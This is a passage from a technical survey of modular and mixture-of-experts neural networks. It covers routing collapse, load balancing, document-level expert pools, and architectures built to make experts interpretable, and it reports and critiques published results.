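Adding goals that separate the leading hypotheses to a policy that already followed curved edges helped only a little, raising accuracy from 95.6% to 96.4% and reducing the median number of steps from 30 to 28. Voting had a larger effect on speed. As the number of modules grew, the system needed far fewer steps while its accuracy stayed roughly level. Part of that gain may come from the stopping rule rather than from voting. The system always stopped once two modules had reached a conclusion, and the fastest two of sixteen modules will tend to finish sooner than both modules in a system of two, even without voting.

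The results give some evidence that legible parts can perform well on a task that suits them. After one view of each object, Monty named about 50% correctly, compared with about 30% for a vision transformer trained from scratch. A vision transformer pretrained on 14 million images learned to name the objects about as efficiently as Monty. But the objects appeared alone and did not move, and the computation needed for recognition grows in proportion to the number of objects Monty knows. The experiments tested votes and goals but not the hierarchy of learning modules, so the upward message about parts and wholes remained a design.

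The builders wanted legible parts because, according to the Thousand Brains Project's *FAQ*, they can make fast progress when they can visualise the system, debug it and propose changes in intuitive terms. They left out several more realistic models of neurons for the same reason. They also decided that modules should pass up what they infer. In predictive coding, a rival theory of the brain, a level instead passes up the error that remains after a prediction, which a person cannot interpret without also having the prediction.

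A shared format is also commercially attractive. The Thousand Brains Project's *Long-Term Goals and Principles* foresees outside developers building modules that work with all existing ones. The protocol would guarantee that a new module's messages have a location, a rotation and features in the right fields, but not that two developers' modules apply the label "mug" to the same things.

### Levels that do not form a ladder

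Hawkins and colleagues accept that there is ample evidence for a hierarchy in the cortex, but argue that it is better described as a heterarchy, in which regions work in sequence and in parallel at the same time. The conventional account of vision follows the natural assumption that each level of a hierarchy is more abstract than the one below. In that account, low regions of the cortex detect edges, middle ones detect shapes, and only high ones recognise objects.

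Hawkins and colleagues start with connections that a strict hierarchy doesn't explain. The first and second visual regions, V1 and V2, each receive input from the eye that hasn't passed through the other. As far as anatomists know, every cortical column has an output that can affect movement. Regions for different senses, such as vision and touch, are also directly connected, which would be of little use if they represented only edges and textures. Hawkins and colleagues conclude that every region learns whole objects, and that hierarchical connections record how objects fit together.

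On this view, a region has no fixed degree of abstraction. At one moment, the upper region represents a dog and the lower one its head. When attention shifts, the upper region represents the head and the lower one an eye. Two regions can therefore cover many levels of structure over time.

If a builder copies this arrangement, a label such as "level 2: whole objects" will be wrong much of the time, and a reader will need to know what each module was attending to when it sent a message. The upper module also has its own sensors, so a reader could not explain its conclusions from a complete log of the messages it received from below. Any learning module in Monty can send a goal to the motor system, so a reader also cannot trace every goal to one module at the top.

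The neuroscience is still a proposal. Hawkins and colleagues say that most experiments are not designed to detect whole-object models in the early sensory regions, and the Thousand Brains Project acknowledges that it doesn't know exactly what the "whole objects" in V1 would be. Readers face this difficulty whether or not the theory is right about brains, because engineers can and do give upper modules direct inputs.

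### What the receiver uses besides the message

In OpenHA's second step, the lower network receives the screen image as well as the abstracted action. The logged message may be a clear order to mine the oak log at a certain point, but the network may be responding mainly to the image. If players in the training recordings nearly always chopped the tree in front of them, a network could learn to chop whatever tree is in the middle of the screen. Its behaviour would match the messages whenever they referred to that tree.

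The problem is greater in a variant that Wang and colleagues call Chain of Action, where a single model writes the abstracted action and then the key presses:

P(A, a | ins, obs) = P(A | ins, obs) · P(a | ins, obs, A)

The last factor contains the instruction as well as the image. When the model acts, it still has all the information it used to write the message, so it could produce sensible key presses while ignoring the message. The same uncertainty arises when language-model agents delegate work in plain English but also share files that aren't mentioned in their messages.

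Success rates cannot distinguish these possibilities, because an agent can succeed either way. A builder can test which is true by showing the lower network a screen with a tree and a sheep, and replacing the order to mine the log with an order to approach the sheep. Suppose the agent goes to the sheep in 60 of 100 such trials and to the tree in the other 40. In those 40, the agent did not pursue the target named in the readable record.

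## Training modules so that they specialise

A builder can fix the levels and messages of a modular system before training, but in most systems training determines what each module does. The training objective usually rewards only correct output. Suppose a network with two modules must learn both addition and multiplication, and each input includes a sign for the operation. One solution sends additions to module A and multiplications to module B. In another, A takes every input whose first number is below ten, B takes the rest, and each learns both operations. In a third, A does everything and B is unused. If all three produce the right answers, the objective does not favour the first over the others.

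### How modules collapse

The third outcome is module collapse, and a feedback loop makes it likely. Modules start out with random differences, so the router sends slightly more inputs to some of them. Those modules receive more updates and improve faster, which raises their scores and brings them still more inputs. *Branch-Train-MiX* (Sukhbaatar, Golovneva and colleagues, 2024) points out that top-K selection makes recovery unlikely, because an expert that never ranks in the top K receives no training signal. The favoured experts also become bottlenecks while the neglected ones learn too little, according to *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026).

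The load-balancing loss counteracts the loop, but at some cost to the main objective. To avoid that cost, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts*, give each expert i a bias bᵢ and select the K experts with the highest sᵢ + bᵢ. After each batch, the training program adjusts the biases:

bᵢ ← bᵢ + u · sign(c̄ − cᵢ)

Here cᵢ is the number of tokens expert i received, c̄ is the average over all experts, and u is a small step (0.001 worked best). The bias affects only which experts are selected, and the output weights still come from the original scores.

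For example, three experts might have scores of 0.60, 0.55 and 0.50, with only one allowed to be active. The first has been overloaded, so its bias has fallen to −0.08, while the others have biases of 0. The biased scores are 0.52, 0.55 and 0.50, so the second expert gets the token, with a weight of 0.55. The original scores can't explain this choice, because they favoured the first expert. The choice depended partly on how much work other texts gave the first expert earlier in training.

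In a model with 3 billion parameters, the busiest expert in a layer received on average 52% more tokens than an even share with the balancing loss, and 4% more with the biases. The biases also slightly reduced perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 7.97 to 7.92.

Kirsch, Kunze and Barber (2018), in *Modular Networks*, avoided collapse without any balancing device. Their method starts by assigning every training example to randomly chosen modules, then alternates between two steps:

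1. For a small batch of examples, draw several new choices of modules from the controller (their name for the router). Compare these with the choice stored for each example, and keep whichever choice a has the highest p(y | x, a) · p(a | x). This is the probability of the correct answer with those modules, multiplied by the controller's probability of choosing them.
2. Hold the stored choices fixed and take many gradient steps on both the modules and the controller.

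This is a partial version of the expectation-maximisation procedure that Jordan and Jacobs used for their tree. The modules collapse if the second stage has too few gradient steps. With enough steps, each module can learn its current examples before the next reassignment.

On the Penn Treebank, a collection of about 900,000 words, choosing one of 15 modules per word gave a perplexity of 229.7. A network that always ran the same three modules did worse, at 241.3, although its modules used three times the computation. A standard mixture-of-experts method with noise in the router did worse still, at 422.6. Some modules had recognisable specialities, such as numerals, the starts of sentences, or the word "the". But on a small image dataset, the modular network fitted its training images better and did not classify new ones any better, because the controller overfitted to particular features.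 The method also has to store a choice for every example and return to it later, which is awkward for a language model trained on a single pass through a trillion tokens.

### Balance within a small batch

Large training runs divide each batch among many processors. Most open-source frameworks computed the balancing loss separately for each processor's share, called a micro-batch, and averaged the results. *Demons in the Detail* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that this suppressed specialisation, because a micro-batch holds only a few texts, often from one domain.

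Suppose there are four experts and two micro-batches, one of computer code and one of literature. A well-specialised router sends the code evenly to experts 1 and 2 and the literature evenly to experts 3 and 4. Within each micro-batch, two experts each receive half the tokens and the other two receive none, so the balancing term before its coefficient is 4 × (½ × ½ + ½ × ½) = 2. The penalty would be the same if half the experts never received any tokens at all. When tokens are counted over both micro-batches together, each expert has a quarter of them and the term is 1, its value under even routing. Using the micro-batch version therefore pushes similar tokens onto different experts for reasons unrelated to their content.

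The remedy is to share the counts among processors before computing the loss. In a model with 3.4 billion parameters, Qiu and colleagues lowered perplexity from 7.35 to 7.20 by counting over 512 sequences instead of 4. This global balancing also made specialisation visible. Many experts had a selection frequency above 0.2 on mathematics, whereas under micro-batch balancing none exceeded 0.15 on code or mathematics. Because a larger count is also less noisy, which might have explained the gain, the team ran a control that counted over a random sample of the whole batch, no larger than a micro-batch. Its perplexity was 7.21, almost as good as with the full count, which shows that the variety of texts mattered more than the number of tokens.

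Replacing the loss with selection biases doesn't solve the problem by itself. In shorter runs, the bias method reached a perplexity of 8.52 when it counted over 4 sequences and 8.08 when it counted over 512. Switching a model to global balancing a tenth of the way through training gave only a little over half the benefit, probably because routers settle early. Global balancing made the largest model's training 5.8% slower, and adding back a very weak micro-batch term cut the slowdown to 2.6%.

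Major developers have since adopted these fixes. According to *Seeing but Not Thinking* (2026), Qwen3 uses the global loss, and DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-VL use biases. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence for specialisation is mainly how often each expert runs on each kind of text. This doesn't establish what an expert does, since one that runs often on mathematics might be handling digits or the word "therefore".

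### Learned routing against a known answer

No one knows the correct division of labour for natural text. Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022), in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, therefore made up tasks for which they did know it. In the simplest, each example contains two random inputs and a label c for one of R rules, and the correct output is

y = α_c x₁ + β_c x₂

Each rule has its own α and β, so the ideal system has one module per rule. Other versions of the task suited attention and recurrent networks. The team trained about 20,000 models of four kinds on tasks with 2 to 32 rules. Monolithic models were single networks. Modular models learned to weight their modules from the whole input, and a variant learned to do so from the rule label alone. Oracle models used the label directly to switch on the right module.

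To measure collapse, they compared each module's share of the work, p(m), with an even share of 1/R. The worst-case measure is

C_W = 1 − R · min p(m)

and reaches 1 if any module is idle. An average measure adds up the shortfalls of all under-used modules, scaled so that total collapse gives 1. For specialisation, their main information-based measure is

S = 1 − I(m; r) / log R

where I(m; r), the mutual information, is the amount that knowing the rule reveals about which module is active. A score of 0 is perfect. Two further measures ask how far the modules' activations are from a one-to-one match with the rules, and whether the modules' shares change correctly when some rules become more common. Four imaginary routers for four equally common rules show why one number isn't enough:

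| Router | Worst-case collapse | Average collapse | Specialisation score S |
|---|---|---|---|
| One module per rule | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Every module weighted equally on every rule | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| One module idle, another covering two rules | 1 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| One module covering all rules | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The oracle usually performed best, especially with many rules, so specialisation was useful, but learned routing captured little of that benefit. Modular models generally beat monolithic ones, though often by a small margin, and with few rules the monolithic models sometimes did better. On the specialisation measures, learned routers beat random activation but remained far from the oracle. Collapse and poor specialisation both got worse as the number of rules grew. Even the variant whose router used only the rule label did not reliably learn a one-to-one assignment of modules to rules.

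These models were trained on the task loss alone. Mittal and colleagues suggest load balancing as a possible remedy. Balancing would help with collapse, but the case in the second row of the table already satisfies a balancing loss perfectly, so training needs a further signal about which inputs belong together.

### EMO: one pool of experts per document

*EMO* (Wang, Bhagia and Min, 2026) uses document boundaries as that signal, so it needs no subject labels. Tokens in one document usually concern the same subject, so EMO makes them share a limited pool of experts during training.

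For each token t, the router first computes probabilities pₜ over all the routed experts. EMO averages these over the document's T tokens and keeps the d experts with the highest averages as the pool D:

D = top d of (1/T) Σₜ pₜ

It then sets the probabilities outside the pool to zero and rescales the rest:

p̂ₜ(i) = pₜ(i) / Σ_{j∈D} pₜ(j) for i in D, and 0 otherwise

Each token uses its k best experts from the pool, weighted by p̂ₜ. The layer adds their weighted outputs to the output of a shared expert.

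Here is a document of three tokens in a layer with six routed experts, a pool of three and two active experts per token:

| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Expert 4 | Expert 5 | Expert 6 | Ordinary choice | EMO's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 1, 2 | 1, 2 |
| Token 2 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 2, 4 | 2, 4 |
| Token 3 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 3, 1 | 1, 4 |
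| Average | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.05 | | |

The pool consists of experts 1, 2 and 4. Token 3 would ordinarily have gone to expert 3 first, but the pool excludes expert 3 because it scored low on the rest of the document. Within the pool, token 3's probabilities add up to 0.55, so its weights become 0.30 / 0.55 = 0.55 for expert 1 and 0.20 / 0.55 = 0.36 for expert 4. Over many documents, restricting each document's tokens to a shared pool encourages experts useful for the same subject to form a group.

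Training became unstable when expert load was balanced within each micro-batch, because this pushed a document's tokens towards as many experts as possible while the pool restricted them to a shared set. Global balancing removed this conflict by letting different documents use different experts. Test models trained with a fixed pool of 32 experts did comparatively well when later run with 32, but scored lower with 8 or all 128. EMO therefore draws the pool size d at random for each document, from k up to the full number of routed experts.

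The main model has 14 billion parameters, of which 1 billion are active for any token. Each layer has 128 experts, 127 routed and one shared, and 8 are active per token. Wang and colleagues trained it on 1 trillion tokens, then on 50 billion more with a falling learning rate. They also trained an ordinary MoE model of the same design for comparison.

They then tested whether part of the model could work alone. For each subject area in MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, they ranked the experts by average routing probability on a few sample questions, kept the top ones in each layer and deleted the rest. EMO's score fell by about 1 percentage point when 25% of the experts were kept, and by about 3 when 12.5% were kept. The ordinary model's score fell by about 10 and 15 points. It still did poorly when a more elaborate method chose the experts, so bad selection alone didn't explain its weakness.

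The next table gives EMO's MMLU scores without further training of the subsets. The last column is for a model trained as an ordinary MoE on the first trillion tokens, then with document pools on the final 50 billion.

| Experts kept per layer | Pools from the start | Pools only at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 42.8% | 42.3% |
| 64 | 42.5% | 41.3% |
| 32 | 41.4% | 38.8% |
| 16 | 39.9% | 35.4% |
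| 8 | 36.1% | 32.1% |

Late training therefore makes an existing model somewhat more modular, but it is no substitute for starting early.

Wang and colleagues describe the full EMO model as matching the ordinary one, which is slightly generous. EMO scored higher on MMLU (42.8% against 42.4%), but lower on the average of five text-generation tests (57.9% against 59.7%) and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems (12.0% against 13.9%). It also scored 0.8 points lower on each of two other multiple-choice measures. All these differences had the same direction in shorter runs on 130 billion tokens, so the pattern is probably not chance. A builder who wants separable experts should expect a small loss in performance.

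The subset averages also leave out MMLU's "other" category, a mixture of leftover subjects. In the shorter runs, subsets of EMO did worse on that category than small models trained from scratch. This would be expected if the experts had divided up by subject, since a mixed test has no single group of experts to keep. The small losses therefore apply only to tasks narrow enough to have such a group.

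To see what the groups had in common, Wang and colleagues sorted tokens from 12,000 documents into 32 clusters by their routing probabilities. The ordinary model's clusters were mostly grammatical, such as prepositions or proper names. EMO's included health and medicine, news reporting, and US politics and elections. A language model, Claude Code, wrote these descriptions, so they are interpretations. Web documents that already had one of 24 subject labels provide stronger evidence. In EMO, different subjects activated clearly different sets of experts, especially in later layers, while in the ordinary model most pairs of subjects had very similar activation patterns. Early layers showed little division by subject in either model.

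### Experts trained on labelled data

One way to make experts specialise is to train each on different data. In Branch-Train-MiX, Sukhbaatar and colleagues made three copies of the language model Llama-2 7B and trained them separately on mathematics, code and Wikipedia. They used the copies' feed-forward networks as experts, added the original model's feed-forward networks as a generalist expert, and averaged the remaining parameters. They then trained the combined model on all the data so that a new router could learn to choose among the experts.

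After this last stage, the experts' labels no longer fully matched their roles. Without load balancing, the model relied heavily on the Math expert and hardly used the Code expert. With balancing, the Code expert became the dominant expert for mathematics as well as code. The model often sent GSM8K tokens to the Code expert and the generalist, but it used the Math expert more on a harder mathematics test. Balancing hardly changed the average over five tests (34.7 against 34.6), but the GSM8K score fell from 34.6 to 29.8 while the score on a coding test rose from 19.5 to 27.4. The label "Math expert" therefore describes the expert's training data accurately but is a poor guide to its later role. It also understates what the expert learned, because training on mathematics before the merger had nearly doubled the model's score on the same coding test.

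*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) ties experts more firmly to their labels. The system is for organisations that want to contribute to a model without sharing their data. Each organisation trains its expert alongside a frozen copy of the same public model, so that experts trained separately can still work together. Each expert has its own row of router parameters, which starts as the average of numerical summaries of the owner's documents. The owner then trains this row along with the expert. Combining the experts requires only stacking their rows, and removing an expert means deleting its row and its parameters.

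In tests with eight experts, the router tended to send text to the expert for its domain, though it also used the public expert often. Deleting the news expert reduced the quality of generated news but hardly affected other tasks. In a comparison with four experts, FlexOlmo averaged 47.8, compared with 36.9 for the public model alone. An MoE trained on all the data together averaged 51.5 with about twice FlexOlmo's computation and 46.3 with the same amount.

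Unlike EMO, FlexOlmo guarantees that if a dataset's owner withdraws, removing one expert removes every parameter trained on that dataset. The model may still keep some of the expert's abilities. For example, it may write competent news without the news expert, because it also learned something about the same events from public data. EMO avoids the difficulty of labelling data and can form groups that no one thought to name, but people have to work out what those groups are, and no document trains only one group.

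### Does a trained hierarchy use its tiers?

Arranging experts in tiers may also fail to give the tiers different jobs. *E = T · H/(O+B)* (Zhang, 2026) compared small image classifiers with 16 experts in four tiers of four against flat versions with a single pool of 16. On the 200-class TinyImageNet, the tiered models averaged 47.54% and the flat ones 47.29%. On the 100-class CIFAR-100, the tiered models scored 65.88% and the flat ones 64.40%.

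Three tiered models that differed only in their random starting values reached nearly the same accuracy on TinyImageNet, but distributed the work differently:

| Run | Tier 0 | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45% | 18% | 9% | 28% | 47.7% |
| B | 16% | 16% | 21% | 46% | 47.9% |
| C | 33% | 35% | 13% | 20% | 47.0% |

In a three-tier model, the middle tier received only 2.2% of the inputs. Shares also changed during training. In run A, tier 2's share of inputs fell to 0.9% at epoch 30 and then recovered to 9.1%.

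Zhang concludes that the hierarchy adds little accuracy but makes the model's organisation visible. The experiment better supports the reading that the tiers are just names for groups of interchangeable experts. As the paper describes the design, one router scores all 16 experts together and picks two, and the flat control differs in having no tier labels. If so, different runs would use the tiers differently by chance, and labelling tier 0 "attribute-level" would not mean that it handles attributes. The evidence is also thin, with at most two or three runs per design, and the paper reports no unused experts for the tiered TinyImageNet models in one place and three or four in another.

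Even so, the flat control and the repeated runs are worth copying. It is reasonable to credit a tier with its own function when the design makes it different, such as by giving it different inputs, a slower timescale or a smaller set of states, as in Konidaris's taxi. Without such a difference, a builder needs evidence that the tier does the same work in every run.

### Checking specialisation during training

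Because routers settle early, it pays to look for trouble from the first checkpoints. A workable procedure has five steps.

1. Before training, set aside text with labels for subject and for simpler properties such as word type and position. Compute any balancing statistics over the global batch.

2. At each checkpoint, record every expert's share of the tokens, layer by layer. An average over layers can hide one that has collapsed. Don't delete an idle expert at once, since experts sometimes recover.

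3. Compute the two entropies that Kirsch and colleagues used. Entropy measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. H_a is the average entropy of the router's probabilities for single inputs, and H_b is the entropy of its probabilities averaged over the batch. With four experts, decisive and varied routing gives H_a = 0 and H_b = 2 bits. An undecided router gives 2 and 2, while collapse onto one expert gives 0 and 0. The difference H_b − H_a is the number of bits by which the input determines the choice.

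4. Find out which property of the input those bits reflect. A router that assigned words to experts by their spelling could also score 0 and 2. Measure the mutual information between the chosen expert and each kind of label, then repeat the calculation with shuffled labels to see how much would arise by chance. If word type predicts the expert much better than subject does, the model has grammatical specialists, whatever their names.

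5. Keep only the experts that a subject uses most, and test the model on that subject and on others. Then do the reverse by deleting those experts and keeping the rest. Compare both results with random deletions of the same size, and repeat the whole procedure on a second training run.

The first deletion test in the last step checks whether a group of experts is sufficient for a subject, and the second checks whether it is necessary. EMO's results show that a small group is sufficient. Wang and colleagues suggest that developers could also switch off groups, for instance to withhold specialised biomedical knowledge that someone might misuse. That would require the group to be necessary, and a sufficient group is not necessary if other experts hold copies of the same knowledge. The removal of FlexOlmo's news expert was a test of necessity.

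Neither test shows that anyone understands the group. A quarter of EMO's experts still contains more than 3 billion parameters, and a doctor who knows that those experts suffice for medical questions still can't tell whether an answer depended on the patient's symptoms or on a stray word in the prompt. A module can also be easy to understand but useless alone, such as one that only reverses the meaning of a phrase after "not". Training for separability makes the part of the model that has to be searched smaller and more stable, but a builder has to put further constraints on the experts themselves to make their computations readable.

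## Building experts that can be read directly

Ordinary MoE training already makes the inside of an expert somewhat easier to read than a dense layer. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, compared the two using probes that could use only k neurons to detect a concept. A probe needs a larger k when the concept is spread over more neurons. They found that single expert neurons (k = 1) often scored close to the best result at any k, while single neurons in dense models did much worse. The advantage grew as routing became sparser.

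But an expert affects the rest of the model only through the vector it writes, which the layer adds to those of the other active experts. Even if the neurons inside each expert are interpretable, the sum may not be. Researchers have therefore tried stricter designs, with tiny experts, mostly silent neurons, experts reduced to a single direction, or a separate place for each expert to write its output. Some agent builders apply a similar idea in sparse mixtures of shallow control policies. *SAE Interprets MoE* (2026) instead interprets the experts a model already has, using SAE features to label the 128 experts of one layer.

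### A quarter of a million experts per layer

When a layer has more experts, each has less to cover. *Multilinear Mixture of Experts* (2024) tested this in image classifiers by switching off one expert at a time and recording which classes lost accuracy. The more experts the layer had, the more the loss from switching one off was concentrated in a single class.

Memory limits how far a builder can take this. Park, Ahn and colleagues (2025), in *Monet*, got around the limit by assembling experts from interchangeable halves. Each layer stores 512 bottom halves and 512 top halves. Any bottom half can join any top half, which gives 262,144 experts. The expert made from bottom half i and top half j computes

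Eᵢⱼ(x) = Vⱼ σ(Uᵢx + bᵢ) + cⱼ

The bottom half (Uᵢ and bᵢ) turns the token vector x into a few hidden values, σ is a simple non-linear function, and the top half (Vⱼ and cⱼ) turns the hidden values into an output. One router scores the bottom halves and another scores the top halves, and an expert's weight is the product of its two halves' scores. Each layer has several pairs of routers, called heads. During training, one extra loss term spreads tokens over all the halves, and another pushes each router to put most of a token's weight on one half.

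Suppose a head picks bottom halves 3 and 7 with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, and top halves 5 and 9 with weights of 0.7 and 0.3. Four experts then run: (3, 5) with a weight of 0.42, (7, 5) with 0.28, (3, 9) with 0.18 and (7, 9) with 0.12. The head can't use (3, 5) and (7, 9) without the other two, so the experts are only partly independent. A developer can switch off a single expert, but retraining one would also change the 1,022 others that share a half with it.

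Park and colleagues trained models with 850 million, 1.4 billion and 4.1 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, along with slightly smaller dense models. A second version of Monet, which joins left and right halves instead, performed better than the one described above. Its average over eight benchmarks was 0.6 to 1.0 percentage points below the dense model's with no examples in the prompt, and 0.7 to 1.7 points below with five. Running a model on SAE output lowers scores far more. Replacing the feed-forward outputs of Google's Gemma 2 2B with SAE reconstructions reduced its average from 57.1% to 47.3%.

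The evidence that individual experts are readable consists mostly of examples. One expert responds to U.S. states, and another to the ends of the names Maxwell and Einstein. Park and colleagues also present two experts that respond to "Bay", one in "Bayesian" and one in "Bay Area", as a sign that experts respond to meaning and not just spelling. But seven of the ten examples for the "Bay Areas" expert are the word "Water", mostly in names such as "San Diego County Water Authority", so the label fits poorly. When the team had a Monet model describe its own experts, its descriptions of the "Cartilage" expert included a thin, protective membrane. Park and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure the quality of these descriptions.

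Their deletion tests are stronger evidence. They assigned an expert to a subject if its routing probability was at least twice as high for that subject as for any other, then deleted all the experts assigned to one subject. Accuracy in that subject on the MMLU exam fell by 5.5 points for chemistry and 4.7 for biology, but only 0.8 for law. Scores in the other subjects usually changed by less than 2 points. Monet models of this size score about 35% on an exam where guessing gives 25%, so a 5-point loss is large and a 1-point difference means little. In OLMoE, an ordinary MoE model, no expert met the criterion for any subject.

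Programming languages gave the clearest result. In a version of Monet trained on code, deleting the Python experts lowered the share of Python problems it solved within 100 attempts by 30.6 percentage points. The share in five other languages fell by 1.1 points on average. Deleting the JavaScript experts had a weaker effect, lowering the JavaScript share by 9.1 points.

These tests show what groups of experts are needed for, but explaining one output requires considering the experts that ran together. In sample output from Park and colleagues' code repository for the phrase "City and County of San Francisco", 11 experts were active for "of" and 102 for "County". When so many are active at once, a combination can have a meaning that none of its experts has alone. A commenter on *Interpretable by Construction*, a forum post by a builder of similar models, gave the example of two experts that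 could mean "dog" and "cat" when active separately but "bird" when active together. Labelling the experts one at a time would miss the "bird" meaning.

The post's writer, whose models allow up to 12 experts per layer for each token, suggested checking whether pairs of experts are active together more often than chance predicts. If one expert is active on 10% of tokens and another on 20%, they would both be active on 2% if they were independent. A much higher figure would be a reason to examine the pair, but it would not prove there is a hidden code, because experts that simply detect "doctor" and "hospital" would also often be active together.

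### Keeping most neurons silent

MoE-X has larger experts and is designed to make the neurons inside them readable. *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* (Yang, Venhoff and colleagues, 2025) builds on the observation that wide networks with sparse activity are more likely to learn interpretable units. Training such networks directly takes a lot of compute. An MoE layer provides the width with less compute because only the selected experts run.

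MoE-X also enforces sparse activity within each expert. According to Gao and colleagues, it uses ReLU, a function that turns every negative value into zero. Four neurons with inputs of −1.2, −0.3, 0.8 and −2.0 would output 0, 0, 0.8 and 0, so a reader has only one active neuron to explain. The smoother functions common in language models would let small values through from all four. The router also favours the experts with the sparsest activity, so it would favour an expert that uses 40 neurons on a token over one that uses 400.

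Yang and colleagues tested MoE-X on chess and natural language. They report that it performs comparably to dense models, has better perplexity than the 2019 model GPT-2, and is more interpretable than SAE-based methods. An ordinary MoE model of the same size is a more informative comparison than GPT-2, because sparse routing by itself usually improves prediction and could mask any loss from making the model readable.

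The routing rule also makes a router's log harder to interpret. An expert may have received a token partly because it would use few neurons, not because it suited the content. And a neuron that is usually inactive can still respond to unrelated concepts.

### Converting a finished dense model

Monet and MoE-X require training a new model. Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice*, convert the feed-forward layers of an existing dense model. They freeze the original layer and train a replacement, called a mixture of decoders, to reproduce its outputs.

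A feed-forward layer has an encoder, which turns the token vector into hidden values z, and a decoder, which turns z into the output. An earlier kind of replacement, the transcoder, has a much wider hidden layer in which only K units are active for each token. Each unit can add only a multiple of one fixed vector, so with K = 32 the output has to be a blend of 32 fixed vectors, and detail goes missing. A mixture of decoders keeps all of z and makes the choice of decoder sparse:

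y = Σ aₙ Wₙᵀ z

Here Wₙ is the n-th decoder and aₙ is its gate value, which is zero for all but K decoders. Storing 21,490 separate decoders for one layer of the smallest GPT-2 would take about 51 billion parameters. Oldfield and colleagues therefore give all the decoders one shared matrix D, and each decoder has only its own list of scaling factors, cₙ. The formula then becomes

y = (Σ aₙ cₙ) ∗ (Dᵀz)

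where ∗ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate. Suppose the shared part Dᵀz is (2, 4, −1), and two decoders are active with gate values of 2 and 1 and factors of (1, 0.5, 2) and (0.5, 1, −1). The combined factors are (2.5, 2, 3) and the output is (5, 8, −3). As long as no factor is zero, each decoder can produce as many independent output directions as D can, so sparse selection doesn't flatten the output as it does in a transcoder. The whole layer has 37.7 million parameters, about eight times as many as the layer it replaces.

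Oldfield and colleagues converted layers in four models into mixtures of decoders, the largest model being Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters. The models predicted text better with these layers than with transcoders at every level of sparsity tested. To measure readability, they tested whether probes on the gate values of single decoders could detect, for instance, categories of news. They also strengthened 100 decoders one at a time while the model continued the words "Let's talk about", and had two language models rate the results for a shared theme and for fluency. On both measures, mixtures of decoders were about as good as transcoders, so their advantage is in fidelity to the original layer.

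The gate value is the readable part, and it can show that a certain decoder is active on sports news. The decoder then rescales 768 coordinates of a shared output that depends on all 3,072 hidden values, and nothing in the design makes that step readable.

### One direction in, one direction out

Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026), in *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, simplify the expert itself as far as possible. Each of their experts reads one direction of the token vector h and writes one direction back:

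Eᵢ(h) = uᵢ · SiLU(dᵢ · h)

The product dᵢ · h is a single number. SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and shrinks large negative ones to nearly zero. The result scales the fixed output vector uᵢ, so if dᵢ · h is 3, the expert outputs 2.86 times uᵢ. Such an expert is called rank-one because all its outputs lie along one line.

The router projects the token vector down to 64 numbers, scales the result to length 1, and compares it with each expert's centroid, a learned point that represents that expert. It compares them by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors in the same direction and 0 for two at right angles. The experts with the most similar centroids run.

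To label an expert, Ternovtsii and Bilak take its vector uᵢ and apply the matrix that the model uses at its last step to score every word. The resulting scores show which words the expert makes more likely. One expert in the last layer promotes "before", "after", "prior" and "earlier", and another promotes London, Paris, Berlin and Rome. Such lists are a less direct guide to experts in early layers, because later layers can transform those experts' outputs.

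The model has eight layers of 1,024 experts. Ternovtsii and Bilak inspected the top ten words for all 8,192 and sorted the experts roughly as follows:

| Kind of expert | Share |
|---|---|
| Monosemantic specialist, with all ten words in one category | 15% |
| Reads one concept and writes another, such as verb stems and their endings | 8% |
| Collects very common words and formatting debris | 12% |
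| Moderately polysemantic | 65% |

The paper describes rank-one experts as "monosemantic by construction", but its own count contradicts this. The construction guarantees each expert a single direction, but under superposition one direction can represent several concepts.

Ternovtsii and Bilak then changed the model as it ran. Moving a token's position towards the centroid of an expert for time words raised the probability of such words on 43 of 44 prompts, with a median increase of 321%. Blocking that expert lowered the probability by 34%, and blocking a geographic expert lowered the probability of place names by 23%. Blocking the experts for numbers and for connecting words such as "moreover" had almost no effect, which they attribute to the router rarely choosing those experts for the test prompts. When they overwrote the geographic expert's output vector, the probability of place names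 fell by 46% on relevant prompts and did not change on others.

Blocking and overwriting are better evidence for the labels than steering, because steering moves a token's position and so changes its similarity to every expert in the layer. As a result, steering towards two experts in the same layer at once cut the effect on time words from +567% to +41%, but the effect was still +513% when the two experts were in different layers.

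Ternovtsii and Bilak also ran the tests on a model with an ordinary linear router and found comparable steering, with increases of up to 293% for place names. That model also predicted text slightly better, with a perplexity of 32.76, compared with 33.93 and 34.62 for two models with cosine routers. They argue that cosine routing still has an advantage because a researcher can find an expert from its centroid without running any prompts. This advantage looks small because the 64 coordinates have no labels, so centroids show only which experts are neighbours. The word lists also come from the output vectors, which rank-one experts have under either router. All of these results come from models with 76 to 84 million parameters, trained on Wikipedia articles.

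### A separate place for each expert to write

Unlike the designs above, the MoWE layer in *Mixture of Wide Experts* (Mankash, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) stops experts from writing over one another. Every selected expert reads the whole token vector but writes only to its own coordinates of the output.

In a standard MoE layer, each expert's output covers every coordinate. MoWE instead divides the coordinates of the layer's output y into slices that do not overlap. It gives slice Sₑ to expert e, whose output uₑ(x) the router weights by αₑ:

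y on Sₑ = αₑ uₑ(x) if the router selects expert e, and 0 otherwise

In the final language models, the vector has 768 coordinates, and each layer has 768 experts, one for each coordinate. Each expert turns the 768 inputs into eight hidden values, then turns those into one number. The router selects 38 experts for each token.

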